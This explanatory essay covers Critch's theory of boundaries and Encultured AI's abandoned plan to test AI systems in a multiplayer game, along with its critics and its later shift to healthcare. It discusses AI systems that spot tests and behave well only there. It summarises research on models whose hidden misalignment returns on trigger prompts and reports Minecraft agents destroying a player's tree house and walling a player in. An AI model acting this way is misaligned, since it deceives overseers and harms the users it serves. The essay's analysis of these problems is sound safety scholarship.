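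Persuasion is a harder case because an argument reaches a person through the ears or eyes, so a sound argument and a clever lie can both have zero infiltration. Critch regards letting someone change your preferences as opening a boundary, but he has no rule for when you should. Bayes' theorem gives the right way to update beliefs on evidence, but he knows of no equivalent for preferences. He hopes that biologists' work on how embryonic cells open and close channels to one another will suggest one.

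This gap affects one of his main applications, corrigibility, which means an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. In Critch's account, a corrigible system opens its boundary to human changes and doesn't influence people's thinking about whether to make them. But the system may still need to explain itself to its overseers, and the leakage measures can't distinguish explanation from manipulation.

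### Whose boundaries count

Critch prefers to base safety on boundaries rather than preferences because observers can in principle detect boundaries by measuring information, but have to infer preferences from behaviour. He also suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever living systems form colonies. If so, people and AI systems with very different values might agree on respecting boundaries. He calls this idea speculation, though he thinks there may be a theorem behind it.

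One reader of Part 1 replied that some boundaries deserve no respect, such as most software patents and national borders that don't match what the residents want. Critch could say that a patent is only a rule, but he lists national borders as boundaries himself. Another reader argued that no fallback would be acceptable to everyone. Someone whose morality demands that heretics suffer will reject any arrangement that leaves heretics safe, and the heretics will reject any that doesn't. This doesn't refute Critch's theory, because bargaining doesn't require everyone to approve of the fallback. But it is a serious problem for an AI that governs everyone, since those who object would have nowhere else to go.

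David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, proposed such an AI in 2022. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes his description of a "night watchman" that would provide only basic security. Its performance would depend on how well it protected the boundaries of the least protected citizen. The citizens might include AI systems as well as humans, and the mathematics of boundaries can't determine who counts as a citizen.

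A night watchman would also fail to prevent some serious harms. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that Dalrymple accepts it probably couldn't stop people from dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary. It could still protect them from violence and pandemics. The post also objects that an AI that only followed a rule against interfering could leave humanity in a dystopia. Consent can make surgery a welcome crossing of a patient's boundary, but an unconscious patient can't consent.

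People can also die without anyone breaching their boundaries. The companies in the production web destroy farmland and use up oxygen, which are outside the human body. Critch's definition partly addresses this, since he also describes an environment hospitable enough for a living system to survive, and he wants AI to respect humanity as a whole as a living system. Protecting people would then mean protecting much of the Earth, a far larger task than keeping out of their bodies and homes.

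### Whether the mathematics finds the right boundaries

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who had developed a related theory of agents, called Part 3a his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year, but doubted the split between active and passive boundaries. He expected that both sides, or neither, would control some parts of a boundary. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to decide which side has more control over each part. Garrabrant agreed that this would put every part in one category or the other, but wasn't convinced the categories would be natural.

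*Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock also has a clear boundary and may last longer than any animal. A reader replied that a hammer destroys the rock's boundary, whereas an injured person acts to preserve theirs. Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions to sustain itself excludes rocks for much the same reason.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets to describe living things before Critch did, and philosophers have made a deeper criticism of his work. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* argues that work in Friston's tradition confuses a statistical tool with a physical boundary. Critch rejects Friston's assumption that organisms minimise surprise, but the criticism still partly applies to him because his measures depend on how someone divides the world into variables and which histories they consider likely. The parts don't have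 to be fixed regions of space, so a boundary can follow an animal as it moves, but then someone has to know what to follow before measuring anything.

The definitions are also far from practical use. Critch's four variables together describe every detail of the world, so nobody could calculate the leakage for a real person without simplifying drastically. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) suggests that an AI might find the boundaries through causal discovery, working out from data what causes what. Its author asked a researcher in that field whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembered the answer as "yeah possibly". Writers on LessWrong were still linking to Part 3a in June 2026, but the post contains no measurements. Encultured AI planned to use its game to test whether AI systems respect boundaries.

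## The game world as a place to test AI among many people

Encultured AI set out its plans in two posts and an announcement in 2022. In the first post, Critch and Hay sorted safety research by how much attention it got from AI researchers thinking explicitly about human survival. They called four topics "trending": making AI systems truthful, teaching them what people want, understanding how they work, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar situations.

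They called two other topics "emerging" because there was still little overlap between the researchers working on them and those worried about extinction. The first, cooperative AI, is research on helping people and AI systems cooperate without letting the systems collude against people. The second, multi-stakeholder control, means sharing one system among people with different values, such as members of rival political blocs.

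AI researchers had studied the "missing" topics, but hardly ever with extinction in mind. Critch and Hay wanted AI that could care for living things, which have soft bodies and imperfect parts and boundaries. Living things can be healthy or unhealthy at many scales, from cells to relations between states. Critch and Hay cited the biologist Michael Levin, whose research shows that genetically cancerous cells can return to normal behaviour if they change how they open and close their channels to one another. They also wanted AI that understands culture. People learn languages and customs from one another over many years, so Critch and Hay proposed testing AI systems in simulations of simplified human cultures. They warned that AI systems might change a culture's values for the worse.

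### The link to ARCHES

In the appendix to its first post, Encultured AI points readers to Sections 6 to 9 of ARCHES, which cover every kind of delegation except single/single. This is good evidence that the founders had the framework in mind. But their 2022 posts never use the term multi/multi, so matching their topics to the four kinds of delegation is an inference.

Multi-stakeholder control is the easiest to match, since it is another name for multi/single delegation. A reader who worked on the problem made the same match in a comment. The appendix gives a small working example, a robot Ken Goldberg built that tends a garden while many web users control it at once.

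The trending topics mostly belong to single/single delegation, where ARCHES lists research directions on learning preferences and explaining a system's decisions. Cooperative AI could be single/multi or multi/multi, depending on whom the systems serve. Even systems with identical goals can fail to cooperate reliably. The appendix cites Scott Emmons, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who found this kind of instability in at least 36% of simple symmetric games.

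Boundaries and culture fit best under multi/multi delegation. Critch and Krueger open that chapter of ARCHES by warning that AI systems may cross property lines and state borders. Their example problem is how an AI could learn a society's unwritten rules. Care for living bodies doesn't clearly fit anywhere, since it matters even when one machine looks after one patient.

Two years after the announcement, Critch confirmed part of this in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He recalls looking for ways to address multipolar risks, first through game theory and then in video game environments that included "caretaking relationships". He explains why he wanted a game, but not how it would have tested each kind of delegation.

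### Why they chose a game

Critch and Hay wanted to test AI systems on real people, and at first they planned to pay them. They then decided to offer a service that people would want anyway. In the second planning post, Encultured AI compared six services on four criteria:

| Service | Safe to grow? | Supply of training data | Geopolitically stabilising? | Can test physical assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
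| Agriculture | Perhaps | Poor | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | Perhaps | Good | Not really | No |
| Education | Less easily | Good | Not really | No |
| Therapy | Perhaps | Hard to get | Unclear | No |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to get | Yes | Yes |
| Video games | Yes | Good | Potentially | Yes, by simulation |

A service is safe to grow if the company could follow market incentives and still serve its mission. Education did badly on this criterion because parents and governments pay for it while young people use it. Governments might also see a rival's progress in educational AI as a tool for propaganda. Healthcare was almost chosen, but privacy rules made it hard to get data.

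The founders made these ratings themselves, and in the last one for video games they assumed that a simulated body is a good enough stand-in for a real one. Partly for this reason, Encultured AI began by working on a physics engine, the software that controls how game objects move and collide. Critch and Hay wanted it to support rich physical interaction between people and AI systems. If the product succeeded, researchers inside and outside the company could run experiments directly with players, who would know about them.

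### What spoiling the fun could reveal

In its announcement, Encultured AI proposed using the game as a test, arguing that if an experimental AI enters the game and ruins the fun for everyone, it probably shouldn't act autonomously in the real world either. The AI might wreck things in the game, or it might subtly change the players' culture in ways they dislike. Critch and Hay hoped eventually to challenge leading AI companies to have their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing". They did not expect the game alone to make the world safe.

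An open-ended game suits this purpose because an AI can play it skilfully and still be a terrible companion. This had happened with language models by late 2024 in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build whatever they like. When a player asked for wood, an AI chopped down the player's tree house, and when a player asked for help staying safe, an AI tried to wall the player in. The interface may partly explain this, since the AI could order wood from anywhere without first looking at its source. A good test would have to distinguish an AI that doesn't understand why people value a tree house from one that didn't see the tree house.

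With many players, the game could also reveal conflicts that no single user would notice. If one group asks its AI to dam a river for a mill, the AI could do exactly what they asked and leave a village downstream without a harbour. Damage to a culture would be harder to spot. If an AI instantly answered every question newcomers had, experienced players might stop teaching newcomers, and a custom that held the community together would disappear without anyone breaking a rule.

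Critch and Hay didn't say whose fun counts. Suppose an AI makes the game 1 point more enjoyable for 70 players and 2 points less enjoyable for the other 30. Average enjoyment rises by 0.1. If those 30 leave, the next survey will cover only players who benefited. Critch and Hay pointed out that people pay for games they enjoy, but revenue gives more weight to big spenders and none to people who have already left. They also didn't explain how to combine votes or complaints. The game was meant to help researchers study how people with different values can share control, but researchers would already need an answer to that problem to judge whether an AI had made the game more enjoyable.

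They also described the test for only one new AI at a time. Suppose a forest in the game grows by 10% a week, and two AI systems each cut down 6% of it each week. Either system could pass alone because the forest would still grow, but together they would slowly destroy it. The test doesn't specify whether one of them should fail, or both, or whoever let them in together. The test as described is therefore closer to multi/single than to multi/multi delegation, no matter how many people play.

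### Whether good behaviour in a game means anything

One reader of the announcement argued that once an AI realised it was being tested, researchers could learn almost nothing from its behaviour in the game about how it would behave elsewhere. Members of the public would not try to keep the test secret, so any AI as intelligent as a human would find out. It could also trick them more easily than it could trick experts. The reader considered letting only a few experts play, but thought this would produce too little training data.

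Another reader agreed, and wanted the public to interact only with well-vetted systems under close surveillance, and new systems to be tested in high-security settings. That would be safer, but the public would then test only the systems that need testing least.

ARCHES had already described the problem of AI systems recognizing tests. Its Direction 20 is about building systems that remain unsure where they are running. Critch and Krueger thought this uncertainty could be useful, because a system that suspected a test might obey a shutdown command to avoid being rejected for deployment. But they warned that a system able to tell tests from reality could behave well only in tests, which would make the results invalid. In a game with many players, their chat would give a system many clues about where it was running.

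An AI may also behave well in a test and badly elsewhere even if it doesn't recognise the test. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a conversation with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes models that learned bad behaviour in training and were then trained further to correct it. They seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. In one experiment, a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones generally behaved well but still became misaligned in response to certain prompts. Players might spend years in a game without recreating the context that triggers the bad behaviour.

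These objections weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Critch and Hay argued only that developers should hold back an AI that spoils the game, not that an AI that plays nicely is safe. Even a failure could mislead, though, because language models can identify Minecraft as a game, and people tolerate pranks and betrayals in games that they wouldn't accept from an assistant. The test would therefore be more useful for screening AI systems early than for certifying them as safe.

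A reader of the first planning post was more pessimistic about the whole company and gave it a 90% chance of failing, though perhaps in a useful way. The reader expected AI systems to become deceptive and seek power by default, and thought systems more capable than humans would have little reason to care about human culture.

### Whether the company could build it

Other readers doubted that the game would ever be made. One, who had worked on several failed games, put the odds at about 80% that the team would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. This reader complained that the website had a lot about AI but nothing about what players would do, and suggested building AI for existing studios instead. Another reader replied that the team included Brandon Reinhart, a professional game developer since 1998 who had spent 12 years at Valve. The critic had missed this but still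 had no idea what the game was about.

A designer of games that mix cooperation and competition added that experience in established genres can make people underestimate how much thought a new genre needs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Encultured AI also posted the announcement, a reader asked why the company didn't start with an AI in Minecraft or Terraria, which already had players and were easy to modify. Critch and Hay hoped to study soft bodies, which was a reason to want their own physics engine, but they could have studied shared forests and conflicting requests in an existing game.

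Encultured AI does not appear to have released the game or published results from it. Two years after the announcement, a reader noticed that the company had moved into healthcare and asked Critch for a post-mortem, including whether another team should take over the designs and any prototypes, but got no answer. The critic was right that the company would give up on the game, though it isn't clear that this happened within a year.

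### The move to healthcare

On its blog, the company presents its move into healthcare as a continuation, calling healthcare "a likely next step for us after gaming". Its long-term goal is "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair cells, organs, people and perhaps groups of people. The company suggests that the theory needed to treat an autoimmune disorder, in which parts of one body are in conflict, may resemble the theory needed to repair a broken political system. The first planning post contained the same idea of health at many scales.

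In 2024, Critch gave a more strategic reason. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate a shift towards the machine industries even if it leads to human extinction, and thinks obedient AI would help them bring it about. Strong companies in the human industries would have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive. He also thinks that developers of healthcare AI have to work out how it can look after people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent.

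Entertainment is on his list too, so this argument alone doesn't explain why he left games. He may have left partly because he had changed his mind about geopolitics. In 2022 he and Hay thought games could be stabilising, but by 2024 he worried that countries would see a rival's progress in entertainment as propaganda. One commenter asked how human industries could keep their influence over regulation without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people would have to hold on to some of that power. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding.

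Encultured AI now does business as HealthcareAgents. Patients can hire the company to gather their medical records, research health questions and help them prepare for doctor's appointments. In its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, the company also offers support for clinicians and lists BayesMed among its service names. Most of its clients are in the United States.

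Critch has said that the company doesn't train its AI tools on sensitive patient data and that patients can delete their records. This addresses the privacy problem that ruled out healthcare in 2022, but it gives up much of the data that made a service attractive for research. HealthcareAgents may help patients, but it doesn't replace the game as a place where outside researchers could test AI systems with many people.

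Critch also runs theMultiplicity.ai, which is closer to the old theme of many people and many systems. According to *theMultiplicity.ai*, a listing on the software review site G2, users ask a question once and get combined answers from models made by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The service summarises where the models agree and disagree, and teams can use it together. But the models only answer questions. They don't compete or act on behalf of different people, so there is little opportunity for a multipolar failure.

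### Shared worlds that others have built

The research group EleutherAI took the cheaper route that readers recommended, choosing Minetest, an open-source engine similar to Minecraft, for a project on alignment problems, including corrigibility. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* says the work is at an early stage and the team is still adding the tools needed to train AI systems in the game.

An experiment that began in April 2026 comes closer to testing several AI systems together. Its developer put four language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, into a persistent world where they can walk around, build things, argue and vote on the rules. Nobody gives them a task, and there is no way to win. Everything they do uses up a shared pool of "attention", which regrows along a logistic curve, fastest when the pool is half full and slowly when it is nearly empty or nearly full.

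A pool like this can collapse quickly when overused. Suppose it holds up to 100 units and regrows by 0.2 × *A* × (1 − *A*/100) units per turn, where *A* is the amount left. At 50 units it regrows by 5 per turn, so four models can use 1 unit each without shrinking it. At 10 units it regrows by only 1.8, so using 4 units per turn would soon empty it. The models therefore have to agree on limits before the pool runs low. The developer ran the world on and off for months before planning a first full cycle of 30 days, so the experiment is still at the design stage.

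The pool measures how well the four models manage together, which Critch and Hay's fun test left out. But the models don't act for anyone, and no people share their world. The simulation by Willis and colleagues included users with conflicting interests, but no real people. Encultured AI's plan was more ambitious than either, since it would have put AI systems among real players who could complain, change their minds or leave.
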